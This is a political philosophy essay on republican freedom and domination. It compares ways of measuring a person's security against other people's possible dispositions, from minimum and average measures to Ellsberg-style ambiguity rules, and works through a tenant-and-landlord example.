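Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, model the reply as a game. A woman wants to walk through town, and a man may try to stop her. She gives up if he intervenes and walks if he doesn't. He values stopping her at v and loses c by intervening, so he gains v − c if he intervenes and nothing if he refrains. He therefore intervenes if v is greater than c. His possible dispositions are the possible values of v.

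In their definition, he has the ability to stop her if two conditions hold:

- She would give up if he intervened.
- He would intervene if he wanted to stop her and cared enough about it.

When one man can act alone, the second condition almost always holds. Now suppose it takes two men, each of whom pays c to take part. If c is 2 and each values stopping her at 10 (invented figures), their gains are:

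| | Second man joins | Second man stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **First man joins** | 8 each | First loses 2, second gets 0 |
| **First man stays out** | First gets 0, second loses 2 | 0 each |

If each expects the other to join, both do, because 8 is better than 0. If each expects the other to stay out, both stay out, because a man who joins alone loses 2 and achieves nothing. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. When both stay out, raising v from 10 to 1,000 makes no difference, since a man who acts alone still can't stop her. The second condition fails, so the men don't have the ability to stop her. Ingham and Lovett call such people a "mere multitude", and say that a mere multitude can't dominate anyone.

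They get the same result when neither man knows how much the other cares. Suppose each man's v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and c is 0.25. If each joins only when his v is at least 0.5, each has an even chance of finding a partner. Joining is then worthwhile when 0.5 × v is at least 0.25, that is, when v is at least 0.5, so each man's rule is a best reply to the other's. Both men join a quarter of the time. But in another equilibrium, neither ever joins.

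Under the model, whether Simpson's villagers have the power to punish the man at the well depends on what they expect of each other. If all of them reject caste and believe that the others do too, a villager who privately changed his mind would expect no help and wouldn't act, so the village lacks that power. If everyone knows that people in the area generally enforce caste rules, the villagers have the power, even if the few standing at the well today would never use it.

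The argument is weaker if the men aren't certain of each other. Suppose one of them thinks there is a chance s that the other will join. He expects s × v − c from joining, so he joins if v is greater than c/s. With c at 2 and s at 1%, he joins if v is above 200. The claim that he would stay out however much he cared is therefore true only if s is exactly zero. Ingham and Lovett discuss a villager who would move first while doubting that anyone would follow, and they say that people may plausibly ignore the possibility of such a villager. So the coordination problem alone doesn't protect the woman, and Ingham and Lovett also need a rule for which dispositions people may ignore.

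The reply also doesn't cover people who can block someone just by refusing. The jetty-builder's neighbours could each withhold consent without consulting the others or losing anything, so her minimum is still 0. A competing shop that turns customers away, however, loses sales and can't expect its rivals to do the same. Ingham and Lovett conclude that firms in a perfectly competitive market don't dominate their customers, and that laws against price-fixing matter because they keep firms from coordinating.

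### Dispositions that everyone can ignore

Ingham and Lovett reject the view that every logically possible disposition counts, because it would make freedom impossible. They propose that a disposition is ignorable if making it common knowledge that the agent lacks it would have no significant practical consequences. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

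For example, one of two friends sharing a house could conceivably be so determined to keep the other indoors that he would go to prison for it. If it became common knowledge that he isn't like that, nobody would act differently, so the disposition is ignorable. A slave-owner, by contrast, only has to get out of his chair, walk across a hot lawn and speak to his foreman to interfere with his slave. If it became common knowledge that he would never take the trouble, his slave could stop flattering him, so the disposition to take it counts, however rare it is.

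This test gives the answer that republicans want about the tenant. Without a lease, she would behave differently if everyone knew that her landlord would never evict her. She might complain about the boiler or spend money on the kitchen. But hardly anyone would change their plans on learning that their landlord isn't an arsonist. The set therefore includes the hostile landlord and leaves out the arsonist, so the minimum is 0 without a lease and 0.90 with one.

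Ingham and Lovett deny that this is just probability under another name. They describe a wife under traditional family law who is certain that her husband would never use his legal power to stop her working. Employers don't know this, so they don't try to recruit her, and because she expects them not to, she doesn't train for a job. Even if the employers did know, she might not know that they did. The husband's possible objection affects her life even though she gives it a probability of zero.

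The example shows that no single person's estimate decides which dispositions count, but estimates still play a part. The employers hold back because they think a husband might well object, and if they thought the chance was one in a billion, they would offer her the job. Tenants ignore the possibility of an arsonist landlord because such landlords are extremely rare. A disposition counts only if people's beliefs about how likely it is, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs, affect what they do.

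These beliefs can also be wrong. If a town mistakenly stops worrying about its police chief, his worst disposition may become ignorable while he is still dangerous. And the test is hard to apply to Gaus's general, because telling the world that he would never fire his missiles would reveal that he had them.

### Freedom as independence

The philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini define freedom as the absence of all constraints by other people, in the actual world and in nearby possible ones, and call it freedom as independence. On the republican conception, interference makes you unfree only if it is arbitrary, or in Pettit's later terms uncontrolled, so a prisoner serving a sentence under a law that the citizens control isn't unfree. List and Valentini think he obviously is, and that he can ask for a justification of his imprisonment even if there is a good one.

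Carter and Shnayderman (2018) argue in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* that nobody could ever have this kind of freedom. In their example, a man called Mark takes a nap while his wife is in the house with a kitchen knife. She is extremely unlikely to stab him, but she could easily do it just by deciding to. The world in which she does is as near as the one in which a kind master turns cruel, because a world can be improbable without being distant. If the kind master's slave isn't free to take a nap, neither is Mark. Nor is Mark free to eat in a restaurant, where the waiter could poison him, or to wait on a station platform.

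Republicans can answer that Mark's wife would be punished for stabbing him, while a slave-owner can beat his slave without punishment. Carter and Shnayderman accept that this answers the knife example, although they find it odd that a power to kill someone doesn't affect his freedom as long as the killer would be punished. They think a larger problem remains, since a group could always take over the state and then do as it liked. Punishment is also never certain. *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (Moen, 2024) reports Dowding's point that criminals often get away with their crimes, and notes that Pettit requires only that punishment be probable enough for people to feel assured. Pettit admits that he can't say exactly how probable that is.

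List and Valentini can't use the impunity answer, because they count every constraint. They might say instead that they care only about interference that the law permits, which would include the slave-owner's beatings and exclude the stabbing. Carter and Shnayderman reply that this contradicts List and Valentini's reason for siding with the prisoner, which was that anything needing a justification counts. The law also permits many petty obstructions, such as Mark's wife getting to the bathroom first or his neighbour mowing the lawn while Mark is trying to sleep. This second objection is less damaging, since a limit like Bryan's could exclude anything too trivial to affect Mark's standing as a citizen.

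Carter and Shnayderman also discuss List and Valentini's example of the USA Patriot Act, which gave the American government extensive powers against suspected terrorists. In the example, Joe is a white, Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota, and Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. On List and Valentini's view, the Act reduces the two men's freedom equally. The minimum is also the same for both men if the worst official could do as much to Joe as to Musa. Only a measure that uses probabilities shows that Musa has much more to worry about.

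### Scope against robustness

Moen's version of List's trade-off between scope and robustness concerns which kinds of interference count, not how many options people have. A definition of freedom has maximal scope if any interference by another person makes you unfree, and maximal robustness if it requires that no one would interfere with you, whatever combination of preferences other people had.

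The two conflict because protecting one person means interfering with another. A guard who keeps burglars out of a house stops them from doing what they want. The court protects the tenant by stopping the landlord from taking back his own flat. If every interference makes someone unfree, enforcing the lease protects her freedom by making him unfree. Republicans avoid this by not counting interference under laws that citizens control as a loss of freedom. They can then demand more protection, but their definition covers less.

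Moen compares the rival conceptions by their scope and robustness. Freedom in Carter and Kramer's sense has maximal scope, since any prevention by another person counts, and minimal robustness, since only the actual world matters. People can clearly be free in this sense. Freedom as independence requires the maximum of both, so Moen agrees that it is impossible. He thinks republican freedom may be possible at some point in between, but says its defenders have not specified how much robustness it requires precisely enough for anyone to be sure.

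Giving up scope helps only up to a point. Moen says that maximal robustness leaves no freedom at all, however few kinds of interference count, because there is always some combination of preferences under which somebody blocks you. The only exceptions are someone nobody can reach, like Robinson Crusoe, and a dictator who has made everyone else powerless. Protecting many options is also harder than protecting few. If other people would leave each option open in 90% of possible worlds, independently of the rest, they would leave both of two options open in 81% of worlds and all of five open in about 59%.

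People might still have freedom as independence to some degree, and Moen considers three ways of measuring it. The first counts all interference, so the interference involved in any protection has to be subtracted from the freedom it provides. The second requires an option to be open in every possible world, so everyone scores zero. The third looks for the best balance between protection and interference by counting the combinations of actions people can actually perform. But Carter and Kramer already measure overall freedom this way, and their measure uses probabilities.

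### Passing opportunity and standing power

We may be able to limit the set by where an agent's power comes from, without asking how likely he is to use it. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) starts with a mugger who points a gun at you in a park. Pettit says the mugger dominates you, and Gädeke asks when the domination began. If it began when he raised the gun, domination seems to be just a kind of interference. If being able to raise it was enough, he also dominated everyone else he could have shot, including a man sunbathing on the grass who never saw him.

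Pettit sets two conditions that narrow down whom the mugger dominates. The mugger must have a power that is more or less ready to use, which he lacks if he left his gun at home. He must also be aware of that power, so he doesn't dominate someone at the far end of the park whom he hasn't noticed. Gädeke thinks the dilemma remains, because it is still unclear whether the mugger dominates people he has noticed but not threatened.

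Gädeke's solution is that domination requires power based on laws, norms or practices that systematically favour some people over others. A slave may be stronger and cleverer than his owner, but the law lets the owner force him to work. An informal norm can have the same effect. She imagines a society that treats a woman's refusal as part of flirting and blames her if she complains. Men there have a standing power over women even if rape is illegal. A mugger who finds someone alone in the park has only a passing opportunity, so he doesn't dominate his victim unless such laws, norms or practices also back his power.

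In the tenant's case, we can apply this limit without estimating how many landlords are hostile. The law gives a landlord the power to end a tenancy that has no lease, so the set includes the disposition to use that power. The set excludes the disposition to burn the building down, because anyone with matches could do that without a power granted by law. The minimums are therefore again 0 and 0.90. The set also excludes the disposition to use the knife in Mark's kitchen. Gaus's general is harder to place, because he kept his missiles both through luck and through the failures of regulation that Bryan blames on institutions.

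One drawback of this approach is that it ignores muggers, and people want to be safe from them too. It suits the republican objection to living by someone's permission, but it would be useless to the guard with two sites, because a thief's power consists entirely of opportunity. She has to consider whatever a thief could do, and she has to ask which attacks are likely before deciding whether to prepare for one man with a crowbar or twenty with explosives.

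Standing power also depends on how other people would behave. Men would have little of the power that Gädeke describes if courts convicted 99% of rapists, and a great deal if they convicted 1%. But these are probabilities of what courts will do, which the minimum already includes in q(d), not of whether a particular man will commit rape. When someone's power comes from a clear legal rule, we can therefore limit the set without weighing his own dispositions.

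When the powerful agent is a group, we can no longer ignore how probable its members' dispositions are. Each white customer in the café was powerful because the others would probably have backed him, so their dispositions were part of his power. To find out whether the customers could throw a man out, we have to ask what each would probably do if another started to.

The same difficulty affects the tenant's lease. Her chance with a hostile landlord is 0.90 on the assumption that the judge will probably apply the law. If the set also included every disposition the judge might have, such as a willingness to take the landlord's money, the lease's minimum would also be 0. Moen reports a similar point from Simpson's 2019 rejoinder to Lovett and Pettit, that the norms behind good institutions can change, so people still depend on one another's wills. A republican can add a court of appeal in case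 the judge is corrupt, but then has to assume that the appeal judges are probably honest.

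## Measures between the minimum and the average

Instead of leaving the arsonist out of the set, a cautious person can keep every disposition in it and doubt the probabilities.

She often has reason to doubt them. A club treasurer who plans to steal the reserve once it is large enough will keep perfect accounts until then, just as an honest one would. The members therefore learn very little from ten clean audits about which kind they have. They can't defend a figure of 1% against someone who proposes 3%, but they do know that most treasurers never steal anything.

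### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a choice made with this kind of partial knowledge. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You win $100 if you correctly bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random. Would you rather bet on red or on black? And would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

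Most of the people Ellsberg asked chose red over black, and then "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Both times they chose the known odds, since exactly 30 balls are red and exactly 60 are black or yellow. But no single estimate of the number of black balls can explain both choices. The first suggests an estimate below 30, and the second suggests one above 30.

The choices also conflict with the sure-thing principle of Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice dominated the field. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same when the ball is yellow, the size of that payment shouldn't affect which bet you prefer. Ellsberg tested his questions on seminar audiences that included many of the leading theorists. Some never broke the principle, some broke it and felt guilty, and others, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him, broke it and kept their choices after thinking about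 the conflict.

These were informal conversations, and Ellsberg only wanted to show that reasonable people could depart from the theory after reflection. A minority preferred the unknown odds both times, and he thought them no less reasonable than the rest. So the urn example is better evidence that caution is permissible than that it is required.

Ordinary maximin can't explain the choices, because each of the four bets might win nothing. Ellsberg proposed that people act as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests, even though they don't expect it.

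### The lowest average in a range

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, a 1989 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, analyses a rule that gives this kind of caution an exact form. The rule uses a set of probability assignments, C, instead of a single one. You work out an option's average result under each assignment in C and judge the option by the lowest of these averages.

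If C includes every possible mix of black and yellow balls, a bet on red is worth $33.33 and a bet on black is worth $0, because there may be no black balls. "Red or yellow" is worth $33.33, because there may be no yellow balls, and "black or yellow" is worth $66.67. The rule therefore recommends both popular choices.

Applied to security, it becomes:

score = the lowest value of the sum of p(d) × q(d), for any assignment p in C

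If C contains one assignment, this is the average measure. If C contains all of them, it includes one under which the agent is certain to have the worst disposition, so the score is the minimum. Other choices of C give measures in between. The tenant who knew only that 0 to 10% of landlords were hostile would score A at 0.8834 and B at 0.9446, so she would choose the lease. She would go without the lease only if she could lower the top of her range below about 3.5%. The bottom of the range doesn't affect the scores, so a tenant who thinks the share is between 9% and 10% gets the same ones.

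Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will choose as if following this rule. Most of the axioms are standard. Under the distinctive one, uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two options won't mind letting a lottery choose between them. In the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth $0. If you toss a fair coin to decide which to bet on, your chance of winning is one in three whatever the mix, so the coin toss is worth $33.33. Someone with a single estimate of the mix would never think the coin toss better than both bets. The guard with two sites gained from randomising in the same way.

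However, the theorem doesn't determine which set a person should have. Two tenants could read the same evidence, use different sets, and both satisfy the axioms. C may therefore reflect a person's temperament as much as her information.

### Mixing the average with the minimum

Ellsberg's own rule was to mix two numbers, the average under your best estimate and the lowest average you can't rule out. If you can't rule out any assignment, the second number is the minimum measure. With a weight of w on it, the score is:

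(1 − w) × average + w × minimum

For the two tenancies this gives:

A: 0.9725 × (1 − w)

B: 0.9491 × (1 − w) + 0.90w

The two scores are equal when 0.0234 = 0.9234w, so w is about 0.025. A tenant who puts even 3% of the weight on the minimum should take the lease. At a weight of 10%, A scores 0.875 and B scores 0.944.

Both tenancies are at their worst with a hostile landlord, so the mixture is equivalent here to an average that gives that landlord a higher probability. Putting 2.5% of the weight on the minimum is like raising that probability from 1% to about 3.5%, where the two tenancies have the same plain average.

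The mixture also deals with Harsanyi's objection to maximin, because the patient would refuse her operation only if she put about 70% of the weight on the murderous surgeon. But the weight on the worst case stays the same however rare hostility is. With a weight of 5%, a tenant who is certain that her landlord is benevolent still scores 0.9405 without the lease and 0.9475 with it. She would therefore choose the lease, even though it lowers her actual security by four percentage points.

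### Averaging over the worst few per cent

Another compromise is to rank the dispositions from worst to best and average only over the worst part. For the worst 5%, that means the 1% of landlords who are hostile and the 4% who are indifferent:

A: (0.01 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.80) / 0.05 = 0.64

B: (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.94) / 0.05 = 0.932

A larger tail takes in some benevolent landlords, and A begins to catch up. If the tail has size t, and t is at least 0.05, the scores are equal when:

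0.032 + 0.99 × (t − 0.05) = 0.0466 + 0.95 × (t − 0.05)

This gives t = 0.415, so B is better for any tail smaller than 41.5% and A for any larger one.

| Part of the distribution averaged | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.9725 | 0.9491 |
| Worst 50% | 0.955 | 0.948 |
| Worst 41.5% | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| Worst 5% | 0.64 | 0.932 |
| Worst 1% | 0 | 0.90 |

Averaging over the worst 5% is also a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. It gives the same score as letting C contain every assignment of probabilities that makes no disposition more than 20 times as likely as the original estimate does.

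Unlike the mixture, a tail average changes when a danger gets rarer. If only one landlord in a million were hostile and 4% were still indifferent, the ranking would reverse at a tail of about 18% instead of 41.5%. For tails smaller than that, the lease would be better mainly because it protects the tenant from the indifferent landlord.

The result depends heavily on what we rank from worst to best. If we rank tenants by what finally happens to them, 2.75% lose their flats under A, so 45% of the unluckiest twentieth still keep theirs. Under B, 5.09% lose their flats, so nobody in the unluckiest twentieth keeps theirs. A therefore wins with a score of 0.45 to B's 0. This ranking treats a tenant who missed a payment the same as one whose landlord wanted her out, so it can't give special weight to landlords.

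### Who could justify the numbers

With each compromise, people have to argue about a parameter instead of about probabilities. The size of C represents how wrong the estimates could be. The weight w can represent either a belief about the chance that the estimates are worthless or how much the tenant dislikes being exposed to the worst case. The tail size represents how unlucky we should imagine she is in her landlord.

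A tenant can choose a weight for her own home without justifying it to anybody, but a government that imposes fixed leases on everyone has to justify its caution to the additional 23 tenants in every thousand who lose their homes. It can't just cite the usual 5% tail, which is mostly a custom borrowed from statistics. But it may not need an exact figure. People who disagree about whether the tail should be 1%, 5% or 20% can all agree on the fixed lease, because it ranks higher for any tail below 41.5%.

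The size of C is easier to defend when there are old forecasts to check. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) studies citizens' assemblies, panels of randomly selected volunteers who discuss public policy. Organisers choose the members to match quotas for features such as age and education, but some members drop out at the last minute and leave the panel unbalanced. Organisers can estimate each volunteer's chance of dropping out from past assemblies, though the topic or the weather may make those estimates wrong.

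In the model, an adversary sees how the organisers have chosen the panel and then changes the dropout probabilities to do the most damage to the quotas. He can raise or lower each one by up to γ, but he can't change the expected number of dropouts in the whole pool. If γ is 0, the estimates don't change. If γ is 0.15, a volunteer with an estimated 10% chance of leaving could have any chance from 0 to 25%. Raising γ moves the model from the average case towards the worst case. For the tenant, a γ of only 2.5 percentage points is enough to make B better than A.

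Gambhir and colleagues tested their method on data from six Australian assemblies. They used idealised panels, on which a volunteer could count as a fraction of a person, and measured the organisers' loss as the largest gap between the panel and a quota. They prepared panels for an adversary of an assumed strength, then exposed them to adversaries of the same or a different strength. The loss was smallest when the assumed and actual strengths matched. When they didn't, overestimating the adversary's strength tended to produce a larger loss than underestimating it.

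The result is a useful warning against excessive caution, but it doesn't apply to every adversary. People who drop out of an assembly aren't trying to ruin it. The guard with two sites lost far more by ignoring a real thief than by preparing for one who never came. Organisers can also compare their forecasts with the actual dropouts and choose γ accordingly, which a tenant with one landlord or a country with one superintelligence can't do.

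### Changing plans and refusing information

Critics of these rules say they lead people to act against their own plans. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, including an aversion to information.

The urn shows how this happens. Someone who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule plans to bet on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Before she bets, a friend offers to look at the ball and tell her whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins with either bet. If it isn't, the chance that it is red is somewhere between one third and 1, and the chance that it is black is between 0 and two thirds, so she now prefers to bet on red and abandons her plan.

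With her friend's help, she ends up with a bet that wins if the ball is red or yellow, which she values at $33.33. Without it, she would have kept a bet she values at $66.67. If she can foresee this, she should be willing to pay up to $33.33 for her friend to keep quiet. Someone with a single probability assignment would never pay to avoid free information that she could ignore.

She could decide in advance to stick to "black or yellow" whatever she hears. But after learning that the ball isn't yellow, she would bet on black because of a prize for yellow that she can no longer win. If yellow had never paid, she would have bet on red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to letting bygones affect a choice like this, and list sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs among the absurd results.

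In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), the economist Klaus Nehring accepts part of the criticism, agreeing that the existing models hadn't shown Ellsberg's choices to be a rational response to ambiguity. He thinks the aim should be robustness rather than avoiding ambiguity, and that robust choices depend on their context and may legitimately break the usual rules of consistency. The urn example gives this some support. Black is a good bet alongside yellow because the two together cover exactly 60 balls. Without yellow, a bet on black no longer covers a known number of balls, so it isn't obviously foolish to change your mind about it.

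That explains why the plan changes, but it is a weaker justification for paying to remain ignorant. A person who can commit to a plan in advance has less need of such a justification, and people can be committed through constitutions or long leases. A society could choose its rules by their lowest average and make them hard to change afterwards. But citizens who later receive the information may see no reason to keep a choice that made sense only without it.

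Al-Najjar and Weinstein also complain that sets of probabilities offer no useful way of learning from experience. The problem is worst for the minimum measure. If C includes an assignment that makes the landlord certainly hostile, good behaviour that a hostile landlord might also have shown will never reduce that certainty. A narrower range can respond to evidence, but someone still has to choose the starting range. Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge in *Rejoinder* (2009) that the standard theory has a gap here too, since it doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable in the first place.

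They explain the urn choices by saying that people have learned to distrust unknown odds when somebody could be manipulating them, and then apply the habit to an urn that nobody has tampered with. This is a much stronger objection to caution about urns than to caution about landlords and treasurers, who do have some control over the odds. However, if manipulation is the reason for caution, a model of what the manipulator wants may work better than a general dislike of ambiguity.

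### Measuring the distance to a bad disposition

Cote proposes a compromise that doesn't use probabilities. He asks how different the world would have to be before an option closed, rather than whether the option is open in every one of a fixed set of possible worlds. A kind master's slave would lose an option if only the master changed his mind, whereas much more would have to change before a citizen with enforceable rights lost it.

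Cote takes his idea of distance from the philosopher David Lewis, who explained statements about what would have happened by how closely possible worlds resemble the actual one. An option scores 0 if it is closed in the actual world, and 1 if it is open in every world up to some outer limit. Otherwise its score is the distance to the nearest world where it is closed, divided by the distance to the limit. In the simplest version, a person's freedom is the sum of these scores.

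Cote tests his measure on a case from Amartya Sen. Alice is disabled and needs help with many tasks. At first local gangs keep helpers away. Then a charity sends volunteers, and finally she can afford well-paid helpers. The probability that she can do what she wants may be as high with the volunteers as with the paid helpers, but Cote's measure rises at both steps. It rises at the second because the charity could end its help on a whim, whereas a lot would have to go wrong before Alice could find no one to hire.

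But when the scores are added up, many fragile options can outweigh a few robust ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-treated slave has ten options with a robustness of 0.1 each, and a poor but independent worker has three with a robustness of 0.8 each. The slave scores 1.0 and the worker 2.4, but a slave with 25 such options would score 2.5 and count as freer than the worker. Cote mentions a refinement in which extra robustness counts for more when an option is fragile, but this makes the problem worse. If we add up the square roots of the robustness scores, for example, the slave with ten options scores 3.16 and the worker 2.68. A republican would want the opposite adjustment, so that weakly protected options counted for very little.

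Carter and Shnayderman object that there is always some very near world in which someone kills you, which would push every score towards zero. Cote answers this by measuring the size of the whole region around the actual world in which an option stays open, instead of the distance to its nearest edge. Republicans could also keep the original distance measure but count only worlds in which the interference is arbitrary.

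Cote acknowledges several limitations. His measure doesn't distinguish between two people whose options are equally robust, even if one is much more likely to succeed when she tries. It may also rank one person with no choice above another with no choice, because her only option is more robust. And since there are many acceptable ways to measure distance between worlds, he ranks one set of options above another only when they all give the same ranking, which leaves many pairs unranked. He concludes that we need both this measure and one based on probability, because each captures something the other misses.

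### Whether a compromise satisfies republicans

The republican objection to living by permission applies no matter how good the landlord's character is, but good character can raise any score that depends on probabilities. If the landlord is certain to be benevolent, every tail average for A is 0.99, and the lease looks like a pure loss.

A mixture always gives some weight to the possibility of a hostile landlord, and with 5% of the weight on the minimum it favours B however likely the landlord is to be benevolent. This is only because the lease reduces the tenant's chance so little. If the lease instead gave her a 0.89 chance whatever her landlord is like, and he were certain to be benevolent, the mixture would favour going without it, by 0.9405 to 0.89. A larger weight on the minimum would justify a larger reduction in her chance in return for protection, but at any weight below 100%, some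 reductions would still be too large.

Republicans can accept that conclusion by saying that independence and keeping your home are separate goods, and that w sets how much of one to give up for the other. But they can't accept the mixture as a measure of independence, because it would rise whenever the landlord became nicer. It would be clearer to report the average as a measure of the tenant's prospects and, separately, the difference between her highest and lowest chances as a measure of the landlord's power over her.

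Cote's measure comes closest to what republicans want, because a world in which the master has an unlikely change of heart can still be very close to the actual one. But the result depends on why the change is unlikely. The world in which a master turns cruel is close if he is kind on a whim, but it may be distant if kindness runs through his whole character, and his slave would then count as robustly free. To avoid this, republicans would have to measure the distance by what the master could do if he chose to, ignoring how much he would have to change before choosing it.

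## Whether risk from agents differs from risk from nature: the arguments

Suppose two tenants each have a 1% chance of losing their home this year. Rosa's landlord can end her tenancy whenever he likes, and there is a 1% chance that he will come to dislike her and do so. Tom has a secure lease, but there is a 1% chance that the river next to his flat will flood and ruin it. Nothing else threatens either home, so each tenant's average probability of keeping their home, across the landlord's possible dispositions, is 0.99. Rosa's minimum probability is 0, because her landlord would evict her under one of those dispositions, while Tom's is still 0.99, because the chance of a flood doesn't depend on what his landlord is like.

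The arithmetic doesn't justify this difference. Someone could just as easily take the lowest chance over every state of the weather, which would give Tom a minimum of 0 too. The minimum measure is taken only over dispositions, so anyone who uses it has to explain what is special about agents. In some cases the explanation is that attackers adapt to defences, but Rosa's landlord isn't looking for gaps in hers, and the chance that he will evict her is 1%, the same as the chance of the flood.

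### Persons and predictions

In his 2008 reply to Goodin and Jackson, Pettit drew on the philosopher P.F. Strawson's distinction between two kinds of attitude towards a person. When we take the objective attitude, we see him as something to predict, manage or cure. When we have reactive attitudes, such as gratitude and resentment, we treat him as someone who answers for what he does. Holton's example, in *Free Will X*, is that if someone pushes you over, you will probably feel resentment as well as anger.

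Strawson thought we could take the objective attitude towards some people, or towards anyone for a while, but not towards everyone all the time. McKenna and Russell, in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, quote a later passage in which he says that our commitment to the personal attitudes is natural and secure against arguments that those attitudes are unjustified.

In his account of power, Pettit holds that we can't see other people only as objects of prediction, so what they can do to us matters apart from what they will probably do. A forecast that Rosa's landlord has a 1% chance of evicting her describes him the way a weather forecast describes a river. But if she regards him as a person, she thinks it is up to him whether she stays.

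A conclusion about security is harder to draw from this. Reactive attitudes are mostly responses to the goodwill or ill will people show. Rosa would resent an eviction, but it is less clear that she should resent a landlord who could evict her and has never considered it. Treating someone as a person can also mean trusting him. If a friend keeps a spare key to your flat, you don't usually judge how safe your belongings are by imagining him as a burglar, and he might be hurt to learn that you did. Strawson's distinction suggests that a probability leaves out something about Rosa's position, but it doesn't show that her home is less secure than Tom's.

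### Living by permission

A simpler argument is that living by someone's permission is a relation that can exist only between people. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, the political theorist Laborde (2024) defines domination as subjection to another person's will when laws or social norms reliably back that person up, which excludes natural and impersonal forces. Rosa may try to please her landlord by keeping quiet about the broken boiler and complimenting his appearance, but Tom can't improve his chances with the river this way.

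Some of the harms are the same for both of them. Laborde describes a lodger at permanent risk of eviction, who avoids forming ties in the neighbourhood and keeps looking for somewhere else to live. Tom might do the same if he spends every winter watching the water level. These harms can be included in an average in both cases, so they don't distinguish landlords from floods.

Tom has no one he needs to please, but he also can't lower his 1% risk, whereas Rosa can lower hers by pleasing her landlord. Republicans regard this opportunity as part of what is wrong with her position, since Pettit denies that anyone can become free by ingratiation. But a person who cared only about keeping her home would prefer a landlord she could charm to a river.

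### Fear of an unlikely attack

Laborde mainly asks whether people can be unfree because they feel unfree. She discusses young men from racial minorities in the United States and France who fear that the police will arrest or even kill them for no good reason, and women in London who avoid jogging at dusk. Goodin and Jackson would call such fears irrational if they are out of proportion to the chance of an attack. Laborde answers that the fears can reflect real exposure to power, but only under certain conditions.

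The conditions concern who would support the attacker. A slave-owner can rely on the law and on other owners, so his slave is unfree however small the chance of a beating. A mugger in a well-policed city can't rely on anybody, so Laborde agrees with Gädeke that the mugger doesn't dominate his victims. Some police officers and sexual predators are in between, because colleagues may cover up for the officers and a court's prejudices may benefit the predators. The law officially protects their victims, but nobody can be sure that it will work in a particular case. Laborde calls this contingent domination, and says that it makes people unfree in proportion to the probability that would-be attackers will have such support.

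The chance that someone could attack you and get away with it can be much higher than the chance that he will attack. Suppose an officer stops a young man. In this hypothetical case, there is a 30% chance that the officer's colleagues would cover up an assault, and one officer in a thousand wants to assault someone but would do it only if he expected no consequences. If the two chances are independent, the young man has a 0.03% chance of being assaulted but a 30% chance that the officer could assault him and get away with it. He may overestimate the chance of violence and still be right that the law doesn't reliably protect him.

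Both numbers are hard to estimate in practice. According to figures that Laborde cites, American police officers killed 102 unarmed black people in 2015, roughly one in 400,000 of the black population. But that rate is an average over people in very different situations. We could calculate separate rates for young men, for young men in poor neighbourhoods, and for those who dress in a certain way, and it isn't obvious which rate applies to a particular person. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

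Laborde therefore thinks we should start from what the people at risk believe, because they know details that the statistics leave out. Many black American parents, for example, give their children "the talk", which covers where to put their hands and how to speak when the police stop them. But she accepts a fear as accurate only if people can share their evidence for it with others and that evidence isn't false. She says women who believe that strangers are more dangerous to them than domestic violence are probably mistaken, because the available evidence suggests the opposite.

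Laborde concludes that when people meet these requirements, feeling unfree can be part of what makes them unfree. This is harder to accept than the claim that the feeling is good evidence of unfreedom. Suppose two women run in the same park, and only one has heard how badly the local police handle complaints. The police would treat both equally badly after an attack. It seems simpler to say that both women are unfree and one of them knows it.

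On Laborde's account, neither the river nor Tom's fear of it makes him unfree, even if he has excellent evidence for his fear and is right to lie awake when it rains.

### Equal chances of equal loss

If the landlord evicts Rosa, she has to find somewhere else to live, and so does Tom if the river ruins his flat. Until then, both face the same chance of the same loss, and it is hard to see why Rosa should be worse off just because her 1% comes from a person. Suppose a third tenant learns that she has a 1% chance of losing her home, but not how. If she cares only about keeping it, she will want to know the cause only to decide whether to buy sandbags or ask for a lease.

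One reply is that an eviction is also an insult. If so, the losses aren't equal, and an average can include the difference. If losing a home counts as 100 and the insult adds 20, Rosa's expected loss is 1.2 and Tom's is 1. If her chance of eviction fell to one in a million, her expected loss, including the insult, would be almost zero. The insult therefore justifies giving evictions more weight than floods, but not ignoring how likely they are.

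Herington's warning about the neighbour with explosives also applies to Rosa. People who think her position is worse than Tom's may be judging that her landlord wrongs her by keeping her at his mercy, and mistaking this for a judgement that her life goes worse. But Herington's own example, the heart defect, involves no agent, so it can't show that living at someone's mercy does no harm of its own.

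### The source of a constraint

Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, argues that being free to do something means being able to do it, whatever the source of the obstacles. Being able to do it requires the necessary resources as well as the physical and mental capacity. He imagines twins, Harry and Henry, who are alike in most respects except that Harry is blind. Henry seems to have more freedom, although nobody is interfering with Harry. A person alone on an island with 50 square metres to move around in also isn't perfectly free, even though no one is there to stop her. On this view, Rosa and Tom would lose the same freedom if they lost their flats.

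But for Schmidt, the source does matter to whether someone is unfree, because being unfree to do something differs from being merely unable to do it. Most people are merely unable to run 100 metres in under ten seconds, but if you tie a sprinter to a chair, you make him unfree to do it.

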